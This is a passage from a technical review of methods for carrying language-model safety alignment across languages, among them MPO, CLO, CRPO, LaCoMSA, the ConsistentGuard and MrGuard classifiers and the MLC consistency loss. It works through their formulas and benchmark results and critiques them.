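The retention term protects the model's general ability with little loss of safety. Without it, the MT-Bench score fell from 5.26 to 4.41 in Japanese and from 4.11 to 3.46 in Bengali, even though the term applies only to English prompts. The English score hardly changed.

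A more common way to keep a model close to its starting point is a KL penalty, which is similar to the drift penalty in the reinforcement-learning objective. Zhao and colleagues argue that the KL penalty restricts the model too much for the gaps to align. This would explain a lack of progress, but the ASR rose to about ten points above the untrained model's, so something else must have gone wrong too.

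An invented pair illustrates the harm from not dividing by length. Its Swahili answers need twice as many tokens as its English ones.

| | Refusal | Unsafe answer | Gap per token | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20 tokens at −0.50 | 200 tokens at −2.08 | 1.58 | 406 |
| Swahili | 40 tokens at −2.00 | 400 tokens at −2.05 | 0.05 | 740 |

The model has almost no per-token preference for the refusal in Swahili, but the total gap is larger in Swahili than in English because the unsafe answer is so long. MPO with total gaps would therefore reduce the model's preference for the refusal in Swahili. DPO and SimPO would never do this on a correctly labelled pair, since they set no upper target for the gap.

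Pokharel and colleagues left length normalisation out of CAPO, arguing that it unfairly penalises languages that need more tokens. MPO's results strongly favour dividing by length when a loss compares gaps across languages, but the objection has some merit. If two answers differ by 158 in total log-probability, the length-normalised gap is 1.58 when each has 100 English tokens and 0.79 when each has 200 Swahili tokens. Copying the English figure to Swahili would then require a stronger preference in Swahili than the model has in English.

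In the last row of the ablation table, the model being trained computes both gaps, so training can reduce the loss by shrinking the English gap as well as by raising the others. Llama's ASR in English rose from 14.60% to 56.51%, so the languages moved closer together partly because English became much less safe. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 still improved slightly, but less than with a frozen target.

### Translation quality and the need for pairs

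MPO had the lowest ASR with all three sizes of translation model tested, and its results varied little between them. It also did better when language models produced the preference pairs. In one test, Llama translated the English pairs itself, following a method called LIDR. Training on these pairs with LIDR's loss (DPO plus an SFT term) left Llama with an ASR of 81.27% in Swahili and 80.00% in Bengali, compared with 11.12% and 8.89% with MPO. This is the strongest evidence that the MPO loss works well despite bad translations.

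Increasing the number of pairs per language from 100 to 400 brought little benefit. MPO's results stayed about the same, and some of the other methods got worse.

MPO still needs a safe and an unsafe answer in every target language. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues obscures this by describing MPO as an alternative to "requiring (chosen, rejected) pairs in each target language". The formula for $RG^t$ contains both answers, and the original experiment used translations of all the pairs. MPO takes from English only how strongly the model should prefer one answer to the other. A team working on a language without usable machine translation would therefore have to write the pairs or have a model generate them.

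MPO also did much better than three methods designed to transfer general abilities from English to other languages rather than to improve safety. One trains the model on data distilled from its own output in high-resource languages and scored 12.43% on MultiJail. The other two align internal representations and scored 30.24% and 49.77%.

### General ability

Zhao and colleagues used three tests to check whether MPO damaged the models. MT-Bench covers conversation, M-MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and MGSM consists of school mathematics problems. The target-language rows are averages over six languages, or three for MGSM.

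| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Gemma 2 before | Gemma 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, English | 7.31 | 7.25 | 7.71 | 7.83 |
| MT-Bench, target languages | 4.81 | 4.92 | 6.60 | 6.63 |
| M-MMLU, English | 67.70 | 67.10 | 73.40 | 73.40 |
| M-MMLU, target languages | 45.35 | 44.67 | 55.97 | 55.92 |
| MGSM, English | 88.00 | 88.00 | 90.00 | 90.80 |
| MGSM, target languages | 40.13 | 44.67 | 72.93 | 74.80 |

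Most of the changes are very small. The main exception is Llama's mathematics score, which rose because its accuracy in Swahili went from 40.8% to 53.6%. SFT and ORPO raised it about as much, so the gain isn't specific to MPO. Llama lost about two points in Swahili on the exam.

None of these tests measures over-refusal. This is a serious omission because all 700 training pairs reward a refusal, and a model could keep its mathematics scores while refusing harmless questions about medicines or knives.

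### The limits of the anchor language

MPO can transfer only preferences that the model already has in the anchor language. Suppose Llama slightly prefers the unsafe answer to some question in English, with a gap of −0.20, and its gap in Swahili is 0.05. With $\beta = 1$, the weight is +0.25, and training lowers the Swahili gap towards −0.20, making the model less safe in Swahili. Building the pairs from the model's own English refusals makes such cases less likely. A developer can also calculate the English gaps before training and drop any pair whose gap is negative.

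The limit applies to the gap, not the ASR. After MPO, Llama failed on at most 12.38% of the MultiJail prompts in any target language, compared with 14.60% in English before training. Its English failure rate fell to 2.22%, although the main term does not reward widening the English gap. Learning to refuse in six other languages may have made Llama better at recognising harmful requests in general, or just more likely to refuse. Testing it on harmless requests that sound dangerous would help distinguish these explanations.

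## Preference comparisons that cross languages

MPO computes one reward gap in English and another in Swahili, then compares the two gaps. Other methods put an English answer and a Swahili answer into the same comparison, or use a model's English preferences to decide which of two Swahili answers is better. Most of these other methods were designed to make answers in other languages more helpful and were not tested for safety, but the same losses could also be used to train on refusals and harmful answers.

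### Answering in the user's language

Llama 3 can often understand a question in Swahili but answers it in English. To fix this, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) propose cross-lingual optimisation (CLO) in *Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models*. They take an English prompt with a single answer, machine-translate both, and build two preference pairs from the four texts.

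| Prompt | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Swahili translation | English original |
| English | English original | Swahili translation |

The loss combines a DPO comparison for each pair with an SFT term for the Swahili answer:

$$L_{\text{CLO}} = \lambda\, L_{\text{SFT}}^{t} - (1-\lambda)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(z^{t}) + \log \sigma(z^{a})\big]$$

$$z^{t} = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^{t} \mid x^{t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{t} \mid x^{t})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^{a} \mid x^{t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{a} \mid x^{t})}$$

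Here $y^t$ is the Swahili answer and $y^a$ is the English one. The term $z^a$ has the same form for the English prompt, with the two answers swapped. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms in DPO's implicit reward still cancel.

The comparison teaches the model which language to use but nothing about what makes an answer good. To see why, suppose that an answer's implicit reward is the sum of a part $c$ for its content and a part $m$ for how well its language matches the prompt. The two answers are translations of each other, so they share the same $c$:

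$$z^{t} = (c + m^{t}) - (c + m^{a}) = m^{t} - m^{a}$$

CLO trains the model in the same way whether the answer in the data is excellent, useless or dangerous. If the data answers a harmful prompt with instructions for a weapon, the model is trained to give those instructions in Swahili, just as it would be trained to refuse in Swahili if the data contained a refusal. The model learns the content of its answers only from the SFT term.

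Lee and colleagues tested CLO by training five models on 6,400 English examples and their translations, one target language at a time. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests for which a judge model picks the better of two answers. In Swahili, Llama 3 8B trained with CLO beat the same model trained with SFT 83.0% of the time, while SFT followed by DPO won 65.4% of the time. The judging also took into account whether each answer was in the right language, so some of these wins may have come simply from answering in Swahili.

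A later study, which introduced CRPO (described next), got a much worse result when it reran CLO on Llama 3 in Swahili. CLO won only 43.8% of comparisons against SFT alone. The study used fewer examples, translations from a much stronger model, and a different judge. One possible explanation is that its SFT model already answered in Swahili, which would leave little for CLO to improve.

### Ranking four answers at once

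Cross-lingual ranking preference optimisation (CRPO) adds the missing information about quality. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, start from an English preference pair and translate the prompt and both answers. For each prompt in the target language, they then rank four answers and assign each a number called a gain:

1. the good answer in the target language (gain 9)
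2. the good answer in English (7)
3. the bad answer in the target language (5)
4. the bad answer in English (4)

Four answers make six pairs. The ranking loss adds up a DPO loss for each pair, multiplied by a weight $\Delta_{ij}$:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \succ j} \Delta_{ij} \log\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big)\Big], \qquad s_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

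The sum covers every pair in which answer $i$ should rank above answer $j$. The weights come from LambdaLoss, a framework for training search engines to order their results. In the version used for CRPO's main experiments, they are

$$\Delta_{ij} = |G_i - G_j| \left(\frac{1}{\log_2(1+d)} - \frac{1}{\log_2(2+d)}\right)$$

where $G$ is the gain and $d$ is the number of places between the two answers when the model's current scores $s$ put them in order. The bracket is 0.37 for neighbours, 0.13 for answers two places apart and 0.07 for answers three places apart. (A different base for the logarithm would rescale all the weights equally.)

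Suppose that, partway through training, the scores for one Swahili prompt are 0.5 for the good English answer, 0.3 for the bad Swahili one, 0.2 for the good Swahili one and −0.1 for the bad English one. The good Swahili answer should rank first but ranks third. The last column of the table shows how strongly training pushes the two scores in each pair apart, which is the pair's weight multiplied by $\sigma(s_j - s_i)$.

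| Should rank higher | Should rank lower | Gain difference | Places apart | Weight $\Delta$ | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Swahili | Good English | 2 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Good Swahili | Bad Swahili | 4 | 1 | 1.48 | 0.78 |
| Good Swahili | Bad English | 5 | 1 | 1.85 | 0.79 |
| Good English | Bad Swahili | 2 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Good English | Bad English | 3 | 3 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Bad Swahili | Bad English | 1 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

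The pushes on each answer add up to +1.71 for the good Swahili answer, +0.26 for the good English one, −1.05 for the bad Swahili one and −0.91 for the bad English one. Quality counts for more than language, as the researchers intended when they chose the gains. However, the weights depend on more than whether a pair is in the wrong order. The largest weight goes to a pair that is already in the right order, while the pair of good Swahili and good English answers, which is in the wrong order, gets one of the smallest.

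The full loss adds a likelihood term, which is ordinary SFT on the good target-language answer:

$$L_{\text{CRPO}} = (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{SFT}}^{t} + \alpha\, L_{\text{rank}}$$

With the paper's $\alpha = 0.2$, the SFT loss has four times the coefficient of the ranking loss. This helps prevent the failure described earlier, in which both answers become less likely while the gap between them grows. On held-out pairs, CRPO raised the probability of good answers more than the other methods. The SFT+DPO baseline used the same $\alpha$, so the SFT loss alone can't explain CRPO's advantage over it.

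### CRPO's results

Lee, Kim and colleagues sampled 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general English preference set, translated them with a GPT-5 model and trained on 90% of them. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a judge preferred each model to one trained only with SFT, corrected for answer length. A score below 50 means the extra training made the answers worse.

| Language | Llama 3 8B: SFT+DPO | Llama 3 8B: CLO | Llama 3 8B: CRPO | Llama 2 7B: SFT+DPO | Llama 2 7B: CLO | Llama 2 7B: CRPO |
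|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 60.2 | 58.7 | 62.5 | 57.8 | 56.4 | 64.2 |
| Indonesian | 59.2 | 52.4 | 68.0 | 57.9 | 53.8 | 63.8 |
| Korean | 65.0 | 53.9 | 68.5 | 54.3 | 51.2 | 63.0 |
| Swahili | 46.2 | 43.8 | 61.8 | 38.6 | 44.5 | 44.1 |
| Bengali | 34.8 | 35.7 | 53.9 | 34.9 | 33.2 | 37.5 |

CRPO raised Llama 3's win rate against plain SFT in Swahili from 46.2% to 61.8%, and the improvement in Bengali was even larger. For Llama 2, a weaker model, CRPO's win rate was below 50% in both languages and no better than CLO's in Swahili. For Mistral 7B, CRPO improved on SFT+DPO, raising the win rate from 28.0% to 50.8% in Swahili and from 24.6% to 48.7% in Bengali, but this only brought it about level with SFT. CRPO therefore seems to need a model that already works reasonably well in the language.

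English performance was sometimes worse with CRPO than with SFT+DPO. When the target language was Chinese, Mistral's English score was 50.6% with CRPO and 61.3% with SFT+DPO. Llama's English scores were usually higher with CRPO.

Results also depend on how the loss uses the ranking. PRO, an older loss for ranked lists, won only 11.8% of comparisons in Swahili with Llama 3. Weighting all six CRPO pairs equally caused a marked drop in performance because the model drifted into English.

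CRPO's tests cover helpfulness, general knowledge and reading comprehension. None of them measures safety, so the Swahili result doesn't show that CRPO would make a model refuse more harmful requests.

### What the ranking would mean for a harmful prompt

For a harmful prompt in Swahili, the two good answers would be refusals and the two bad ones would be harmful. CRPO would rank the Swahili refusal first, then the English refusal, the harmful Swahili answer and the harmful English one. Ranking the English refusal above the harmful Swahili answer is clearly right for safety, because a harmful answer is much worse than the nuisance of a refusal in the wrong language.

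The best ranking for helpfulness may differ from the best ranking for safety. Lee, Kim and colleagues also tried gains of 9, 5, 7 and 4, which put the bad target-language answer above the good English one. This lowered Llama 3's scores by two or three points in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean and made almost no difference in Bengali, but it raised the Swahili score from 62% to 67%. A developer who tuned the gains for helpfulness in Swahili would choose this version, but on a harmful prompt it would train the model to prefer a harmful Swahili answer to an English refusal.

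The order of the last two places is also questionable. CRPO trains the model to prefer a harmful answer in Swahili to the same answer in English. This has no safety benefit and makes the harmful answer more useful to a Swahili speaker. The effect is small because the other pairs train the model against the harmful Swahili answer much more strongly. Giving both harmful answers the same gain would set that pair's weight to zero.

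CRPO's comparison between the English refusal and the harmful English answer could be valuable for safety because both are originals. The comparison is therefore free of translation errors, even when Google Translate or another system has softened the harmful Swahili answer. But CRPO shares a weakness with DPO, since the model could still assign the highest probability to the harmful Swahili answer when all four scores are in the right order.

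### Using the imbalance between languages

CLO and CRPO both need existing answers to translate. *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-improving* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has the model write its own. The model answers the same prompt in English and in Spanish, then translates each answer into the other language, giving two answers per language. In each pair, the answer first written in English counts as better and the one first written in Spanish as worse. The model trains on these pairs with DPO and an SFT term, and the process then repeats with the improved model.

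The assumption is that a model's English answers, even after translation, are better than the answers it writes directly in the target language. This was a good assumption for Llama 3 8B in Russian, where GPT-4 gave the model's own answers 2.2 out of 10 and its translated English answers 7.8. It was much weaker in Spanish, where the scores were 8.3 and 9.3. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the translated answer in 74% of the Russian pairs but only 57% of the Spanish ones. If the remaining pairs really are in the wrong order, the earlier formula for swapped pairs puts DPO's balance point at a scaled margin of 1.05 in Russian and 0.28 in Spanish.

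The method raised the model's average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo in five languages from 14.7% to 20.9% after one round and 22.2% after two. Progress slows because the training signal depends on the gap between languages and weakens as that gap closes. The English win rate also rose, from 24.9% to 34.1%, so the translated answers were useful examples of what to avoid.

On a harmful prompt, LIDR produces the right preference pair if the model refuses in English and complies in Spanish. If the model complies in English and gives a muddled non-answer in Swahili, LIDR treats the harmful answer as the better one. Poor self-translation can also spoil the pairs, which may be why LIDR did so badly in Zhao and colleagues' safety test.

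### Labelling pairs with English preferences

The same team's next method, in Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, needs no translated answers. It starts from a model that has already had DPO training in English and uses that model's implicit reward as a judge:

1. The model writes ten answers to a Spanish prompt.
2. The implicit reward scores each answer as if it were a reply to the English version of the prompt, with an added instruction to answer in Spanish. A penalty for length stops long answers from winning too easily.
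3. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair for the original Spanish prompt.

In symbols, the score is

$$R_c(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x^{a\prime})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x^{a\prime})} - \alpha\, |y|$$

where $x^{a\prime}$ is the English prompt with the added instruction. The English prompt matters because the model learned its preferences from English prompts. In a check on 100 pairs per language, the scores agreed with GPT-4o on 65% of pairs on average in Spanish, Russian, German and French. Scoring the answers under their original prompts reduced agreement to 56%. Translating the answers into English first reduced it to 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

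The method also works in some low-resource languages. Over two rounds, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali and from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai, but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili. These win rates are not corrected for response length, so they tend to be higher for models that write more.

For safety training, the best of the ten answers would have to be a refusal. In the self-distillation study mentioned earlier, Qwen-3-8B refused harmful Swahili prompts 5% of the time. If each answer independently had that chance of being a refusal, only about 40% of prompts would yield at least one refusal in ten tries ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). For the other 60%, the pair would contain two unsafe answers, and the loss would make one of them more likely. The English judge would also have to prefer refusals, which training on general helpfulness data does not guarantee.

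### Internal similarity as a reward

*LaCoMSA* (Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen, 2026) also picks the best and worst of several answers but scores them differently. It relies on evidence that a model's middle layers represent a text's meaning in much the same way in every language. An answer's basic reward $r$ is its average cosine similarity, in a middle layer, to the model's own English answers to the same prompt.

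On its own, this reward fails badly because an answer in English is often the most similar to other answers in English. After two rounds, almost none of the answers to Spanish, Russian, German or French prompts on AlpacaEval were in the right language. LaCoMSA therefore adds a check based on the final layer, where languages are easier to tell apart. With $\varphi$ as the answer's similarity to typical text in the target language minus its similarity to typical English text, the reward becomes

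$$r' = r\, \sigma\big(0.5\,(\varphi - r)\big)$$

For example, an English answer to a Spanish prompt might have $r = 0.85$ and $\varphi = -0.3$, which gives $r' = 0.31$. A Spanish answer with a lower similarity, $r = 0.80$, and $\varphi = 0.3$ has $r' = 0.35$, so it is preferred.

The next table compares the methods on the same version of Llama 3 8B. It gives each method's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, in per cent, averaged over English, Spanish, Russian, German and French.

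| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 12.3 | – |
| Language-imbalance-driven rewarding (better round) | 13.9 | – |
| Implicit cross-lingual rewarding | 16.5 | 18.2 |
| LaCoMSA without the language check | 12.5 | 6.4 |
| LaCoMSA | 18.8 | 19.1 |

LaCoMSA's lead over implicit cross-lingual rewarding was small after two rounds, and the two methods performed about the same on Meta's own chat version of the model (22.1% against 22.0%). Tran and colleagues tested no low-resource languages.

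Conversation scores, like ASR, can look good even when a model answers in the wrong language. On MT-Bench in Russian, the version without the language check gave only 30% of its answers in Russian after one round, but it scored 8.18 out of 10, higher than LaCoMSA's 7.96.

It's unclear whether similarity in the middle layers would be a good reward for safety. Tran and colleagues found that answers cluster by question in those layers, so a refusal and a harmful answer to the same question might have quite similar representations.

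### Aligning a safety classifier

Some cross-language training targets safety directly, but it trains a separate classifier that screens requests before the main model answers them. A classifier is easier to train than the main model because a request is either harmful or not, and the correct label should be the same in every language.

*Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConsistentGuard, a 3-billion-parameter classifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Training starts with SFT on reasoning from a much larger model, continues with reinforcement learning, and ends with constrained alignment optimisation (CAO), which compares outputs across languages. The classifier judges the same requests in six languages, several times each. For example, if it gets a request wrong in Bengali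 but right in English, the Bengali request becomes the prompt, the correct English output the better answer, and the incorrect Bengali output the worse one.

Unlike CLO's pairs, these differ in whether the answer is correct. The loss adds a constraint to DPO:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(q_a \oplus p_a)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(q_a \oplus p_a)\big]$$

Here $q_a \oplus p_a$ is the successful request followed by its output. The second term penalises the classifier for changing how it handles the case it already got right. The table shows this term's effect on F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed harmful requests against false alarms.

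| Test and language | Before this stage | DPO alone | CAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation, English | 77.4 | 78.5 | 78.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation, Chinese | 77.5 | 72.1 | 76.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation, Bengali | 71.2 | 71.1 | 72.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation, Hindi | 72.0 | 70.8 | 73.3 |
| ToxicChat, English | 84.9 | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| ToxicChat, Chinese | 81.4 | 73.6 | 82.3 |
| ToxicChat, Bengali | 72.9 | 71.8 | 73.6 |
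| ToxicChat, Hindi | 73.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 |

The constraint prevented most or all of the damage that DPO did in Chinese. The gains in Bengali and Hindi were small, 0.1 to 1.3 points, and on OpenAI Moderation the gap between English and Bengali widened slightly.

ConsistentGuard beat the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat in all six languages, but lost to it on OpenAI Moderation in all six, by more than five points in Hindi. Lemofouet and colleagues' claim that it outperforms larger classifiers is therefore only partly true. The result is still impressive because ConsistentGuard started from 1,000 labelled English examples, not counting translations or reasoning from a larger model, while a competitor of the same size used 127,600.

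*MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler route to consistency and makes no comparisons between languages. It fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 30,000 English examples and 6,000 in other languages, then trains it with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier. The main reward is +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, with further rewards for correct formatting, convincing reasoning and reasoning in the user's language. Training begins with close translations and gradually adds versions with local slang, places and customs.

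Reinforcement learning raised F1 by three to five points on three multilingual tests, more than CAO added to ConsistentGuard in any language. On RTP-LX, a toxicity test, MrGuard scored 86.9 in French, Hindi and Swahili, none of which were in its training data, while GuardReasoner, an English-trained classifier, scored 61.4. MrGuard's verdicts also became more consistent across languages, although the reward does not measure consistency. If the label is the same in every language, rewarding correct verdicts also pushes them towards agreement.

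The two classifiers differ in size, data and tests, so these figures don't show that reinforcement learning is better than cross-language pairs. MrGuard's score of 96.2 in unseen languages on MultiJail is also less informative than it looks, because that set contains only harmful prompts and a classifier that flagged everything would score 100. Both systems classify only the user's request. Newer classifiers such as *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) check the model's response instead, which can catch harmful answers to requests that looked innocent.

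## Making internal representations agree across languages

The methods described so far compare answers, so most of them need answers in every target language. In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a loss that needs translated prompts but only English answers. Their multi-lingual consistency (MLC) loss trains a model to form nearly the same internal representation of a request in any language. If the model represents a Swahili request for a weapon much as it represents the English one, training it to refuse the English request should also teach it to refuse the Swahili one.

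### The steps of the loss

MLC adds one term to an ordinary loss:

$$L = L_{\text{align}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{cons}}$$

$L_{\text{align}}$ is DPO, SFT or another standard loss on English examples. To compute the consistency term $L_{\text{cons}}$ for a prompt in $m$ languages, training goes through these steps:

1. The model reads the prompt in each language $t$. At a chosen layer, the code takes the hidden state $h^t$ of the last prompt token. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer outputs for a token.
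2. A linear projection turns each hidden state into a new vector, $r^t = W h^t + b$. Training adjusts $W$ along with the model.
3. Each vector is divided by its length, which gives $z^t$, a vector of length 1.
4. The $m$ vectors become the columns of a matrix $Z$.
5. The code computes the matrix's singular values, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_m$.
6. A softmax turns the singular values into shares that add up to 1, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the largest one's share:

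$$L_{\text{cons}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{\sigma_1/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{\sigma_j/\tau}}\right]$$

The average is over prompts, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the softmax favours the largest value.

### Singular values and rank one

The singular values can be pictured by drawing the $m$ vectors as arrows from one point. Each arrow casts a shadow on any straight line through that point, and the sum of the squared shadow lengths measures how well the line fits the arrows. The largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, is the square root of this sum for the best-fitting line. The next, $\sigma_2$, is the square root of the sum for the best line at right angles to the first, and so on.

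Since every arrow has length 1, the squares of the singular values always add up to $m$, so $\sigma_1$ can only grow if others shrink. The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values above zero. MLC rewards a rank-one matrix, in which all the arrows lie on a single line, $\sigma_1 = \sqrt{m}$, and the other singular values are zero.

With two languages, the whole calculation depends on the cosine $c$ of the angle between the two arrows. The best-fitting line for a positive $c$ runs halfway between them, and the singular values are

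$$\sigma_1 = \sqrt{1+c}, \qquad \sigma_2 = \sqrt{1-c}$$

The table gives the loss at two temperatures.

| Cosine | $\sigma_1$ | $\sigma_2$ | Loss at $\tau = 1$ | Loss at $\tau = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 1.38 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.005 |
| 1.0 | 1.41 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.001 |
| −0.9 | 1.38 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.005 |

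At the lower temperature, the loss is close to zero once the two languages' representations are fairly similar, so training does little to pull them closer. At $\tau = 1$, training keeps pulling them together until they nearly match. This fits the results of Bu and colleagues, who found that higher temperatures made the model safer and more consistent but did more damage to its general ability in other languages. They recommend a value of about 0.2.

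Unlike MPO's loss, the consistency term has no anchor language. It treats all columns of $Z$ alike, so English can move towards Swahili as easily as the reverse. In MPO, leaving the English side free made Llama much less safe in English. MLC avoids this because $L_{\text{align}}$ trains the model on safe English answers at the same time.

### Opposite directions and harmless prompts

The last row of the table shows that the loss wrongly treats a cosine of −0.9 the same as 0.9. Changing the sign of $c$ only swaps the two square roots, so the loss measures how close two arrows are to lying on one line, even if they point in opposite directions. If the English and Swahili arrows started with a slightly negative cosine, minimising the loss would push them further apart.

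MLC takes its softmax over singular values from PMRL, a method for matching images, sound and text described by Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025) in *Principled Multimodal Representation Learning*. Their theory explicitly assumes that no two representations of the same item have a negative cosine, an assumption the MLC paper doesn't mention. Negative cosines don't seem to have arisen in practice, since Bu and colleagues plotted the similarities between languages after training, averaged over 20 test prompts, and found them uniformly high. They also tried a loss that rewards a high cosine for every pair of languages, which can't confuse opposite directions, and the resulting model was only slightly safer.

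A more serious concern is that the consistency term does not separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. It is computed on one prompt and its translations at a time, so it would be at its lowest if the model represented every prompt in every language by the same vector. PMRL has a second term that keeps different items apart to prevent this kind of collapse, and removing it made the results worse on all four data sets tested. MLC has no such term. In related work on search across languages, *MIMO* (2026) reports that two earlier methods brought translations closer together but severely collapsed the space of representations.

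Even a partial collapse could make a model refuse harmless requests. Suppose a model represents harmful English prompts as $(1, 0.2)$ and harmless ones as $(1, -0.2)$, so only the second number distinguishes them. If it represents all Swahili prompts as $(1, 0)$, it can't tell harmful from harmless in Swahili, yet the cosine between each English prompt and its translation is already 0.98. Training can then lower the loss on harmful prompts by moving every Swahili prompt to $(1, 0.2)$, including the harmless ones. The model would then refuse both harmful requests and harmless ones, such as requests for recipes, in Swahili.

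The training data does little to rule this out. Each preference pair needs an unsafe answer, so the prompts are mostly harmful requests, and the DPO term always rewards the safe answer. The appendices contain no test on harmless prompts either. Bu and colleagues have released their code and data, so such a test would be easy to run.

### Two measures of consistency

Bu and colleagues measure cross-lingual consistency in two ways. The first is the variance of the safety rate, the share of answers judged safe, across languages. It is zero when the rate is the same in every language. The second is pairwise agreement (PAG), which they calculate for each prompt $q$ and then average:

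$$\text{PAG}(q) = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathbb{1}\big[s_i(q) = s_j(q)\big]$$

Here $s_i(q)$ is the verdict, safe or unsafe, on the answer in language $i$, and the bracket equals 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 otherwise. Ten languages make 45 pairs. If the answer is safe in nine and unsafe in one, 36 pairs match and the agreement is 0.80. An even split gives 0.44, the lowest value for ten languages.

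Variance can miss inconsistency that agreement detects. If a model is 90% safe in both English and Swahili but never fails on the same prompt in both, the variance is zero and the agreement is only 0.80. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024) found that agreement on individual prompts was generally much lower than overall safety scores would suggest. Yang and colleagues used a simpler version of agreement for their MrGuard classifier, comparing each non-English language with English but not with the others.

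Neither measure says whether a model is safe, so these figures are only useful alongside the safety rate.

### The experiment in ten languages

The team trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on 2,835 English preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and used GPT-4o to translate the prompts into nine other languages. They used each model's final layer for the consistency term. The table shows the percentage of answers to 180 test prompts per language that GPT-4o judged safe. The spread is the standard deviation across languages, in percentage points.

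| Language | Qwen: before | Qwen: DPO | Qwen: DPO+MLC | Gemma: before | Gemma: DPO | Gemma: DPO+MLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 95.6 | 95.0 | 98.3 |
| Chinese | 96.1 | 98.3 | 96.7 | 95.6 | 94.6 | 98.4 |
| Russian | 93.3 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 96.1 | 93.6 | 96.1 |
| Japanese | 92.2 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 92.8 | 94.6 | 97.2 |
| Arabic | 93.9 | 96.1 | 98.3 | 97.2 | 96.8 | 96.7 |
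| Bengali | 53.3 | 70.6 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 92.0 | 95.6 |
| Swahili | 6.1 | 7.2 | 92.8 | 94.4 | 90.9 | 95.6 |
| Urdu | 33.9 | 50.6 | 92.8 | 93.9 | 92.5 | 97.2 |
| Pashto | 21.1 | 30.0 | 91.1 | 41.1 | 48.7 | 95.0 |
| Kurdish | 12.2 | 17.2 | 97.2 | 18.9 | 16.6 | 95.0 |
| Average | 59.6 | 66.4 | 95.9 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 96.5 |
| Spread | 36.2 | 35.3 | 2.7 | 26.4 | 25.5 | 1.2 |
| PAG | 0.504 | 0.544 | 0.970 | 0.739 | 0.779 | 0.999 |

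English-only DPO made Qwen almost perfectly safe in the five high-resource languages but had almost no effect in Swahili. Adding translated prompts raised the rate of safe responses in Swahili from 7.2% to 92.8%, although the training data contained no Swahili answers. MPO and SDRRL, a self-distillation method, averaged 65.5% and 70.3% when the team used them to train Qwen on the same data.

The paper gives Gemma's final average safety rate as 96.8%, but the rates for the ten languages average 96.5%. Its final agreement figure is also too high. If one language has a safety rate of 95.0% and another has 98.3%, their safety outcomes must differ on at least 3.3% of prompts, and such differences across all 45 language pairs limit the agreement to 0.985. Neither error changes the overall result.

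The low starting rates probably reflect incoherent answers as well as harmful ones. On MultiJail, where the judge has a separate label for invalid answers, the same Qwen model had an ASR of only 31% in Swahili before training. On the main test, the judge is told to favour answers that follow the user's instructions, which may have lowered the scores of incoherent Swahili answers. Some of MLC's improvement may therefore come from replacing incoherent answers with clear refusals.

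### Unseen languages, model sizes and other losses

MultiJail also includes five languages that were not in the MLC training data: Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese. The next table compares the average ASR in these languages with the average in five that were in the data.

| Training | Qwen: trained languages | Qwen: unseen languages | Gemma: trained languages | Gemma: unseen languages |
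|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 8.1 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| DPO | 10.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| DPO+MLC | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The improvement carried over almost completely, but the test was fairly easy. Before training, Qwen was already safer in the unseen languages than in the trained ones, and its ASR was only 10.2% even in Javanese, the lowest-resource of the five. The experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would carry over to an unseen language as hard for the model as Kurdish or Pashto.

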